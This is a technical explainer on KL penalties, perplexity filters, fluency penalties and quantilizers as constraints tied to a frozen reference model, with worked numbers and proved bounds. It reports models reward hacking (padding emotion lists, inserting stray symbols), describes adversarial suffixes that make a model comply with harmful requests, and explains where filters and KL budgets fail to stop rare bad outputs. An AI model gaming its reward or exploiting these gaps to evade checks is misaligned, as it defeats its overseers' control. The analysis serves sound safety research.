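# Likelihood under a frozen reference model as a safety constraint

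## What it means for text to be likely under a frozen model

Given the start of a passage, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software generates new text by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. Anyone with a copy of the model can also compute how probable an existing passage is under it, whatever the passage's source. Several AI safety methods rely on this calculation. Developers keep one model fixed, usually an earlier version of the system they are training or protecting, and treat text with a low probability under it as suspect.

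The fixed model is called the reference model, or base policy. It is an attractive yardstick because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay frozen while everything else changes. Using it also means nobody has to list forbidden outputs. However, probability under the reference model measures how ordinary a text is, and a lie or a politely worded request for help with a crime can be ordinary. How much safety a limit on unlikely text provides is therefore an open question for each method, and answering it first requires some arithmetic.

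### From tokens to perplexity

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference model gives these values:

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Surprise (nats) |
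|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| boiling | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The product is 0.000004, or four in a million, even though the sentence is ordinary. Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, here −12.43. Its negative is the text's surprise, 12.43 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

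Every extra token adds surprise, so total surprise is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths. Perplexity corrects for length. *Token Buncher* (2025) defines it as the exponential of the average surprise per token. The kettle sentence averages 2.49 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 12, equivalent on average to choosing among twelve equally likely tokens. Replacing "boiling" with "voting", at a probability of one in 100,000, and leaving the rest unchanged raises the total to 22.3 nats and the perplexity to about 87.

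### Why maximum likelihood gives bad text

Training a model to avoid strange text by maximizing likelihood under the reference model would push it toward repetitive or empty text, a problem researchers knew about before anyone proposed the idea as a safety measure. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used a search procedure to look for high-probability continuations under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the procedure returned the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a wider search, the highest-scoring continuation was to stop immediately. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, so repetition reinforces itself. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of word sequences were repeats when a model always chose its most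 likely next token, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Human writing is usually not the most likely text under a model. People often write somewhat surprising sentences, and a text with no surprise in it is itself unusual. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) compared human and machine text and found that the passages people rated highly tended to carry about as much surprise as the model's own average, well above the minimum.

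The KL divergence deals with this by taking variety into account. Call the model that developers are training or using the policy, written π, and think of it as a probability distribution over the texts it might write for a given prompt. Call the reference model π₀. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)], over texts y that the policy writes.

The average splits into two familiar quantities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity as a lemma:

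KL(π ‖ π₀) = (expected surprise under π₀) − (entropy of π).

A policy's entropy is the average negative log-probability it assigns to its own outputs, and it measures how varied those outputs are. A likelihood penalty uses only the average negative log-probability of those outputs under the frozen model. A KL penalty subtracts the policy's entropy from that average, so if two policies have the same average, the one with more varied outputs gets a smaller penalty.

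Suppose someone asks how a trip went, and the reference model has seven possible replies: "Fine, thanks" with probability 0.4, and six more specific replies with probability 0.1 each.

| Policy | Expected surprise | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference model | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Always "Fine, thanks" | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Only the six specific replies, evenly | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.51 |

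The second policy scores best under a bare likelihood penalty, since it has the least surprise, but worst under a KL penalty. The third policy never gives the most common reply, but is penalized only half a nat for this, because the penalty averages over what the policy writes, not what the reference model would have written. Penalties of this kind are large for adding odd text and small for leaving out ordinary text.

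In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made the same point early on for networks that generate melodies and molecules. They kept a fixed copy of the original network as a source of probabilities. When they only added its log-probabilities to the reward, the best policy was deterministic, always making the same choice in a given situation. When they also subtracted the policy's own log-probability, this introduced the entropy term, and the best policy was no longer deterministic.

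*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) covers both cases with one formula, which puts a weight α on the reference log-likelihood and leaves the entropy term unchanged. At α = 1, this is the ordinary KL penalty, and with no other reward the optimum is the reference model. Above 1, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power α and rescaled. In the trip example, α = 2 would raise the probability of "Fine, thanks" from 40% to 73%. As α grows, the probability of the most likely reply approaches 100%.

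More recent models still have this problem. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained models of three to four billion parameters with log-likelihood under the frozen base model as the only reward. The reward rose throughout, so the optimization worked, but answers got shorter and entropy fell. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 63.5% of the problems on a standard mathematics test at its best checkpoint and 19.6% by the end of training. The same model finished at 66.9% when it was rewarded for correct answers instead. The drop was caused by the shorter answers. When Mittal and colleagues computed likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early did not increase the reward, the model finished at 60.0%.

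Dividing log-probability by length does not obviously help. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tried rewarding both the total log-probability and the average per token, though it used the changing policy's own probabilities, not a frozen model's. Rewarding the total made answers much shorter, while rewarding the average made them longer, presumably because predictable filler raises the average.

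### Three places where the score is used

The KL penalty applies to a model's output during training. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise the true reward or that lower it. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), for example, a model had to name the emotions in a clip. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, and listing more emotion words raised the chance of a match without a penalty, so the model learned to produce long lists. In *Rubric Curriculum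 RL* (2026), a model trained on its own grading of its stories also hacked its reward, leaving a run of stray symbols in the middle of an opening sentence.

A KL penalty clearly discourages the stray symbols, which are very improbable under any sensible reference model. It discourages the emotion words less, since each of them is ordinary English, and the researchers corrected that behavior with a penalty on length. Reward hacking that uses ordinary language may well be the more common kind. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies nonsense that scores well, but it also reviews earlier work and concludes that reward hacking mostly exploits features of meaningful text, such as length and flattery.

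The perplexity filter checks a user's prompt at the time of use and involves no training. It defends against an attack that adds a string of characters, tuned by a search algorithm, to the end of a harmful request. The string can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and it usually looks like gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) proposed computing the prompt's perplexity and rejecting the prompt if the perplexity is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Every request in that collection therefore passes the filter, and the model itself must still recognise and refuse it.

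The fluency penalty applies to written reasoning, again during training. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists switching between languages and piling up special characters as symptoms of over-optimization. A fluency penalty penalizes reasoning that is unlike ordinary language, using either reference likelihood or some cruder check. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows how a likelihood version can work, although its aim was to stop a model that learns from majority votes among its own answers from settling on one answer regardless of the question. It applies the KL term to the reasoning tokens and exempts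 the answer. If the reasoning departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of positions, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. Wholesale collapse therefore incurs a large penalty, but a few altered words in a long and fluent argument would add very little to it.

### The KL-penalized objective and its optimum

Of the three, the KL penalty has by far the most developed theory. Let r(y) be the proxy reward for an answer y. Training tries to maximize

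J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over the policy's own answers and β sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026, though some developers now train without it. In practice the divergence is an estimate. The software samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under both models, and takes the difference.

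The best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write out the KL term and pull out −β:

J(π) = −β · average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution q by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever number Z makes the results add up to 1:

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the bracket leaves

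J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J is largest exactly when π equals q.

It follows that two answers with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) points out. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, and any other answer keeps some probability however bad its reward, so the penalty cannot by itself eliminate a bad output. Proofs are needed to establish how far the penalty can bound the damage.

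A numerical example clarifies the role of β. Suppose there are three candidate answers to a medical question. A is brief and correct. B is correct and more helpful. C is confident filler that the reward model badly overrates.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.29 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
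| C | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

At β = 2 the weights before rescaling are 0.70 × e^0.5 = 1.15, 0.29 × e^1 = 0.79 and 0.01 × e^2.5 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 2.06, gives the column in the table. At β = 0.5 the exponents are four times as large, and C's factor is e^10, about 22,000, which outweighs its low starting probability of 0.01.

The average true reward is 1.28 under the reference model. It rises slightly to 1.32 at β = 2, because B gains more than C does, and then falls to 0.15 at β = 0.5. The average proxy reward rises at each step, from 1.33 to 1.62 to 4.72. A developer who watched only the proxy would conclude that the weaker penalty was better.

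The penalty for reaching C is small because it grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. A policy that always wrote C would have a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.5 the penalty would be 2.3 units of reward. For an answer a hundred times rarer than C, the penalty would only double.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for q has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the method should be understood this way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Their example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)/β) equals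 that probability, and q is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Training then amounts to searching for the policy closest to q, a technique called variational inference.

In the three-answer case, subtracting 5 from every reward leaves the final probabilities unchanged, since Z absorbs the shift, but makes every evidence factor at most 1, so the factors can be treated as probabilities. At β = 2, answer A fits the evidence about a seventh as well as C. At β = 0.5, it fits about one three-thousandth as well. So β expresses how far to trust the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise observes that a strong penalty means a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the reward as close to the absolute truth.

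This reading keeps the same formula and mainly changes the status of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect, which would leave an assistant able to write only one thing. On their account, the penalty is part of what defines the desired behaviour, so a designer would want it even with a flawless reward. The reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the chosen one. However, a correct Bayesian update on false evidence still produces false beliefs, and the right-hand column of the table shows such an update on a bad reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect proxies that a policy can exploit, and that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

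The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but in practice it may not be able to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested toy policies that choose each token based only on the previous one, and so cannot match the target exactly. At β = 0.02, they produced valid output 99.6% of the time, but their entropy had fallen close to zero, even though other policies of the same kind were much closer to the target. A KL penalty removes the direct reward for dull text, but it does not guarantee variety when β is small and the model cannot represent the target.

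### Penalties, budgets and thresholds

A KL penalty sets how much extra reward justifies each unit of divergence, but it doesn't limit the total divergence. If the reward model's flaw were worse and C scored 50 instead of 5, practically all the probability would go to C even at β = 2. A KL budget caps the divergence whatever the reward. With a budget of 0.1 nats, C could reach at most about 8%, whether it scored 50 or 5,000. Developers can enforce a rough budget by stopping training once the divergence hits a limit, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* remarks that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early. Both the penalty and the budget restrict an average over everything the policy writes.

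A threshold, such as the one in a perplexity filter, applies to each text separately. A text that fails cannot make up for it with a high reward or by being averaged with more likely texts. A prompt that passes narrowly is treated the same as one that passes easily.

Length matters for all of these. In RLHF the reward usually arrives once, at the last token, while the software applies the KL penalty at every token, as the training details in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describe. The per-token terms add up to the divergence for the whole text. Even a small drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which is enough for the policy to write every time a text that the reference model would write once in 22,000 attempts. Anyone who quotes a KL figure therefore has to say whether it is per token or for the whole text.

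Averaging can hide a single unlikely word in a long prompt. Substituting "voting" raised the perplexity of the five-token kettle sentence from 12 to 87. In a fifty-token prompt with the same initial average surprise, that substitution would raise the perplexity only to about 15, and a filter on the whole prompt would probably miss it. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in ten-token chunks and rejects it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Within one such chunk, the substitution would raise the perplexity from 12 to about 32.

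## What can be proved about the protection they give

A developer who keeps a policy close to a reference model usually wants some particular event to stay rare, such as the model explaining how to make a poison. In the proofs, a bad event is a set of texts, and it happens when the model writes any text in the set. Let q be the probability of this event under the reference model, and p its probability under the policy. (Here q is a single number, not a whole distribution as in the previous section.) The developer knows, or hopes, that q is small, and wants to know how large p can get.

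### Events with probability zero

If the reference model gives a text zero probability, so does every policy within a finite KL budget, including the optimal KL-penalized policy described in the previous section. Any positive probability would make the log-ratio on that text infinite, and therefore the KL divergence too. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to other measures of distance.

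Language models almost never give anything a probability of exactly zero, because their last step exponentiates a score for each token, and an exponential is always positive. Zeros appear only if the developer adds them, for instance by deleting unlikely tokens before sampling. A commenter on the forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* suggests a similar cut, letting an untrusted model choose only among the actions that make up the most likely 98% of a safe model's behavior. If the safe model never has more than a 1% chance of a lethal action, the commenter argues, the untrusted model can't take one. That works if the safe model concentrates on a few ordinary actions. If it has a hundred equally likely actions, the cut removes only two of them, and the lethal one probably remains available. A cut applied token by token also allows harmful text made of ordinary tokens.

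### Events with a small probability

For q above zero, the useful inequality comes from splitting the KL divergence into parts. Take a bad text y. The policy's probability of writing it is p times the share of y among the policy's bad texts, and the reference model's probability is q times the corresponding share. The log of the ratio is then ln(p/q) plus the log of the ratio of the shares. Doing the same for the harmless texts, and averaging over what the policy writes, gives

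KL(π ‖ π₀) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p · KL(bad) + (1 − p) · KL(rest),

where KL(bad) compares how the two models choose among bad texts, and KL(rest) how they choose among the others. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀).

This bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that running the output of two sources through the same process cannot make the sources easier to tell apart. Here the process replaces each text with the label "bad" or "not bad". A policy that raises the probability of every bad text by one factor and lowers the probability of every other text by another reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the policy.

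Solving for p gives the largest probability that each budget allows:

| Probability under the reference model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | Nats needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 27.6 |

These are weak limits. With a budget of 1 nat, an event that the reference model produces once in a million answers could appear in nearly one in ten of the constrained model's answers. Making the event a million times rarer under the reference model only about halves that rate. This is because the limit depends on the logarithm of q, the event's probability under the reference model. For small budgets, p, the highest probability the constrained model can give the event, is roughly the budget divided by ln(1/q). To hold p below 1% with a budget of 10 nats, q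 would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

The earlier example of 0.01 nats per token also adds up to ten nats over a thousand tokens, so with a drift that looks negligible, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model could happen three times out of four. Keeping the event's probability to about 1% over the same thousand tokens would require an average drift of 0.0001 nats per token. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

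The table assumes a KL budget, but most training uses a KL penalty. A penalty implies a budget if the reward is bounded. The reference model incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's expected reward must exceed the reference model's by at least β times the KL divergence between them. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy has at most 10 nats of divergence.

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a safety scheme based directly on this inequality. The scheme runs a powerful model of unknown safety beside a weaker one that its developers trust, and mixes their token probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as a fixed limit on the divergence allows. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to the divergence in the text's effects on the world. The post argues for this over a limit on the amount of output. A doctor choosing between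 two drugs needs only one bit of advice, but putting it in readable text takes about a sentence. A limit on output tight enough to restrict the advice would therefore leave the system unable to say anything.

The author acknowledges that the bound on the probability of catastrophe is poor and can't guarantee that security measures which work against the weaker model will work against the mixture. One commenter points out that the logarithm turns even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a stabbing into a modest penalty (27.6 nats, in the right-hand column of the table).

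### How much reward a budget can buy

A KL budget also limits how far the average reward can move. Suppose that the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(t(r − m)) under the reference model is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t, where m is the mean reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that

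|average reward under π − average reward under π₀| ≤ σ √(2 · KL(π ‖ π₀)).

The proof needs little beyond the derivation of the optimal policy in the previous section. There, the penalized objective never exceeded β log Z. Measuring reward from the reference model's mean, and applying the sub-Gaussian condition to Z with t = 1/β, turns this into

gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, so we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is σ/√(2 · KL), and substituting it gives the theorem. With σ = 1, a divergence of half a nat can increase reward by at most 1 unit, 2 nats by at most 2 units, and 8 nats by at most 4, so the divergence must quadruple for the bound to double.

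Mroueh notes that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling, since it depends only on how the reference model's own outputs score. If the rewards have somewhat fatter tails, of a kind called sub-gamma, the ceiling includes an added term proportional to the KL divergence itself. For light-tailed rewards in general, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the less specific result that average reward is bounded when the divergence is, and that the gain in reward approaches zero as the divergence does. This result does not hold for heavy-tailed rewards, as the next section explains.

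A ceiling on the proxy reward is not protection in itself, but the same inequality limits changes in both directions and applies to any measurable property of the text, including the true reward. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, its average can't fall by more than σ√(2 · KL), however bad the proxy. This guarantee is useful for everyday qualities such as helpfulness, but much less so for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of a million units, everything else causes no loss, and KL is limited to half a nat. The version of the theorem for bounded rewards then allows an average loss of 500,000 units. The inequality for bad events gives a tighter limit. If the reference model causes the disaster once in a million answers, the policy can cause it about 5% of the time, for an average loss of about 51,000 units.

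The square root is a ceiling, and actual gains need not follow it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace it with an exact formula for the optimal policy π*:

gain = β · [KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically. The formula comes from averaging log(π*/π₀) = r/β − log Z over the optimal policy's texts and subtracting its average over the reference model's texts. In the earlier example of three medical answers, at β = 2, the two divergences are 0.084 and 0.060 nats. Twice their sum is 0.29, which equals the rise in average proxy reward.

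They also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model, so a developer can estimate it from the reference model's outputs before doing any training. The same formula works for a second reward that wasn't used in training, so a developer with trustworthy ratings of the true reward could in principle forecast the β at which over-optimization begins. But a forecast from ten thousand samples would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

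On a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained substantially less reward per nat of KL divergence than the theory allows. Best-of-N, a simpler method that draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. Best-of-N also provides a kind of protection that its KL divergence does not measure.

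### Capping how much likelier a text can become

Best-of-N can return a bad text only if at least one of its N samples is bad, which has probability at most N times q, where q is the probability that a single sample from the reference model is bad. So best-of-100 turns a one-in-a-million event into at most a one-in-ten-thousand event, even if the reward model always scores bad text highest. Mroueh proves, under an assumption about how rewards relate to texts, that the method's KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 nats for N = 100. On its own, a divergence of 3.6 nats guarantees only that the same event has a probability below about 31%.

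The protection comes from a cap on the likelihood ratio, which prevents any text from becoming more than 100 times likelier than it was under the reference model. A cap of c multiplies the probability of any bad event by at most c, because that probability is a sum over texts and each term grows by at most c. The cap also limits the KL divergence to ln c, since the log-ratio never exceeds that. But a limit on KL divergence does not imply a cap. A cap of 100 limits the divergence to 4.6 nats, yet a policy with that divergence and no cap could produce the one-in-a-million event 38% of the time. KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one text hundreds of thousands of times likelier, provided it gives that text in only some of its answers.

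Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule around such a cap. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. If the fraction is the top 1%, each action in it becomes 100 times as likely as under the reference model and every other action gets probability zero, apart from an adjustment at the boundary. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the work, a quantilizer using the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 10 times the reference distribution's, and one using the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody specified.

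Taylor also proved that the method is optimal in a specific sense. As a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum explainer, puts it, if all you know about the true cost is that the reference policy's expected cost is limited, no other rule gets more reward for the same worst-case expected cost. A developer who knows more about the cost can often do better by using that knowledge.

In the medical example, a quantilizer using the top half writes C, the overrated filler, 2% of the time, B 58% and A 40%. Its average true reward is 1.56, compared with 1.28 for the reference model. The KL optimum at β = 2 had a proxy reward of 1.62, close to the quantilizer's 1.66, but a true reward of only 1.32, because it made C six times as likely as under the reference model. These numbers are invented and happen to favor the quantilizer at this setting. A quantilizer using only the top 1% always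 writes C, so its true reward is zero.

The cap holds back good texts as firmly as bad ones. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy with a cap of 100 finds it at most once in ten thousand, while a KL budget of 10 nats would allow it in 76% of attempts. Neither constraint distinguishes a rare brilliant answer from a rare catastrophic one. KL penalties probably owe much of their appeal in practice to their looseness, which makes them poor protection but also lets training achieve something. The toy test in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* shows a milder version of the cap's problem. When the trusted model had learned confident wrong answers for the task, even the best policy near it scored well below the unconstrained one. An untrained model, which made no confident predictions, worked better as the reference.

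Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the trade is worthwhile. He splits true performance into the proxy reward and a remainder that the proxy leaves out, and assumes that human demonstrators lose at most k on the remainder on average. If the remainder is never positive, a quantilizer using the top fraction f has a true performance of at least its proxy reward minus k/f. With k = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1 for the top 10% and at most 1 for the top 1%. If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper limit, plain imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If it has neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

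Carey's experiments support quantilizers less clearly than the theorems do. He trained agents in three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to travel. In all three games, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the proxy reward, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was the only game where the guarantee applied. The agents learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorems.

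For language models, a cap is easier to obtain. If the rewards differ by at most R, the optimal KL-penalized policy multiplies no reference probability by more than exp(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000, which keeps a one-in-a-million event at or below 2.2%. The 10-nat budget implied by the same settings only kept it below 76%. The 2.2% bound assumes that training reaches the optimum, which cannot be relied on, and the cap grows exponentially in 1/β.

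Caps also multiply over repeated decisions. If the cap is 2 for each token, a text of twenty tokens can become about a million times more likely, so the cap no longer protects against a one-in-a-million event. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers. A later forum post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming independent costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. For text, the simple remedy is to apply the cap to the whole answer.

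### Why total variation distance does worse

Like KL divergence, total variation distance limits rare events only loosely. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event, so a limit of 0.1 means that no event's probability can rise by more than ten percentage points. A one-in-a-million event could still rise to a probability of about 10%, which is close to what 1 nat of KL divergence allows.

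Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximizes expected reward under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions it makes likelier than the reference model does are optimal for that reward. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit has raised the probability of an action that is not optimal. Then it has raised the probability of at least one whole sequence that begins with that action. A new policy can move a tiny amount of probability from this sequence to one that begins with a better action and continues optimally. The removal reduces the distance by that amount, because the first sequence was above its reference probability, and the addition increases the distance by no more than the same amount. The new policy therefore stays within the limit and earns more reward, so the original policy was not the best.

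Under a flawed reward, the optimal actions are the ones the designer has most reason to fear, and the theorem holds even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. Moving 10% of the policy's output to a bad text gives a total variation distance of 0.1 whether the reference model would write the text once in a million times, once in a trillion, or never. The KL divergence in the three cases is about 1.1 nats, 2.4 nats and infinity, so it is larger for texts the reference model is less likely to write, though not much larger unless the model would never write them.

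The result concerns how the budget is used, not how large it is. A total variation budget of one in ten thousand would limit the probability of any bad event to q plus one in ten thousand, which is a better guarantee than most KL budgets offer. But the policy would differ from the reference model in only about one answer in ten thousand, so training would achieve almost nothing.

### What a threshold on perplexity bounds

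A perplexity filter examines prompts, which come from users and attackers. The policy didn't generate them, so none of the limits on divergence apply. The protection the filter can guarantee depends on the prompts the developer used to set its threshold.

Suppose the developer collects 999 ordinary prompts and sets the threshold at the highest perplexity among them. If the next ordinary prompt comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it has the highest perplexity and sets off a false alarm is at most one in a thousand. This bound requires no assumptions about language. But attackers do not draw their prompts from that source, so calibrating on ordinary prompts cannot bound the rate of missed attacks. A later section gives the measured rates.

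The threshold provably limits the number of texts that can pass. If a text of n tokens has perplexity P or less, the reference model gives it a probability of at least 1/Pⁿ. The probabilities of all texts of that length add up to at most 1, so at most Pⁿ of them can pass a threshold of P. For twenty tokens and a threshold of 50, that limit is about 10³⁴ texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of that length, so at most about one in 10⁶⁰ can pass.

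At that fraction, the constraint will almost certainly stop someone typing random tokens. But an attacker who searches needs only one string that both passes and works, and the bound allows up to 10³⁴ candidates. It does not show how many of these are harmful. Ordinary harmful requests are fluent English, so they pass easily. The bound also grows by a factor of 50 with every extra token, which is another reason to cap the length of prompts or score them in short windows.

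### How rare the event must already be

All the limits on p depend on q, and they protect less as q grows. If the reference model does the bad thing once in a hundred answers, a cap of 100 permits the policy to do it every time, and so does a KL budget of 4.6 nats. The filter also depends on the reference model, since it passes any output to which that model assigns high likelihood. The case for assuming a small q usually rests on where the reference came from. *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This is reasonable for a human demonstrator doing a familiar task, but a language model only approximates the people who wrote its training text. The next section covers what can go wrong when the approximation is poor.

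Measuring q is also difficult. A developer who samples the reference model three million times and sees no bad event can claim with 95% confidence that q is below one in a million, but only for the mix of prompts in the test. The limits apply to each prompt separately, so if a user finds a prompt on which the reference model misbehaves one time in ten, they give little protection on that prompt.

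Some bad events are already common before training. Suppose a program checks a model's answers and accepts a few wrong ones. These earn the same reward as right answers, so the optimal policy leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If one in ten accepted answers was wrong before training, one in ten will be wrong afterwards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no correction based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts, including regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Their own correction requires auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are right.

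## What can be proved about where the protection fails

A KL budget limits how much reward a policy can gain only if very high rewards are rare enough under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the limit disappears without this condition. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that with some kinds of error, a policy can earn any amount of proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while the true reward stays the same. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

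### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that a text from the reference model scores above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, this tail probability times e^(ax) goes to infinity for every positive a.

A policy can exploit such a reward by writing texts that score above a high threshold t with total probability c/t, where c is a constant, and texts that score below t the rest of the time. Within each group, it keeps the reference model's proportions. The high-scoring texts add roughly c or more to the average reward, however high t is, because each scores at least t. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the reference model's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as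 t rises.

For a concrete case, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. This is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 2. Set t at 10,000 and c at 10. The reference model exceeds the threshold once in a hundred million texts, and the new policy does so once in a thousand. Texts above the threshold score 20,000 on average, so they contribute 20, and the policy's average reward rises from 2 to about 22. The divergence is

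0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

For sub-Gaussian rewards with σ = 1, Mroueh's ceiling would allow a gain of only 0.14 at that divergence. Raising the threshold makes the bargain better still:

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference model | Share above t, new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁴ | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
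| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
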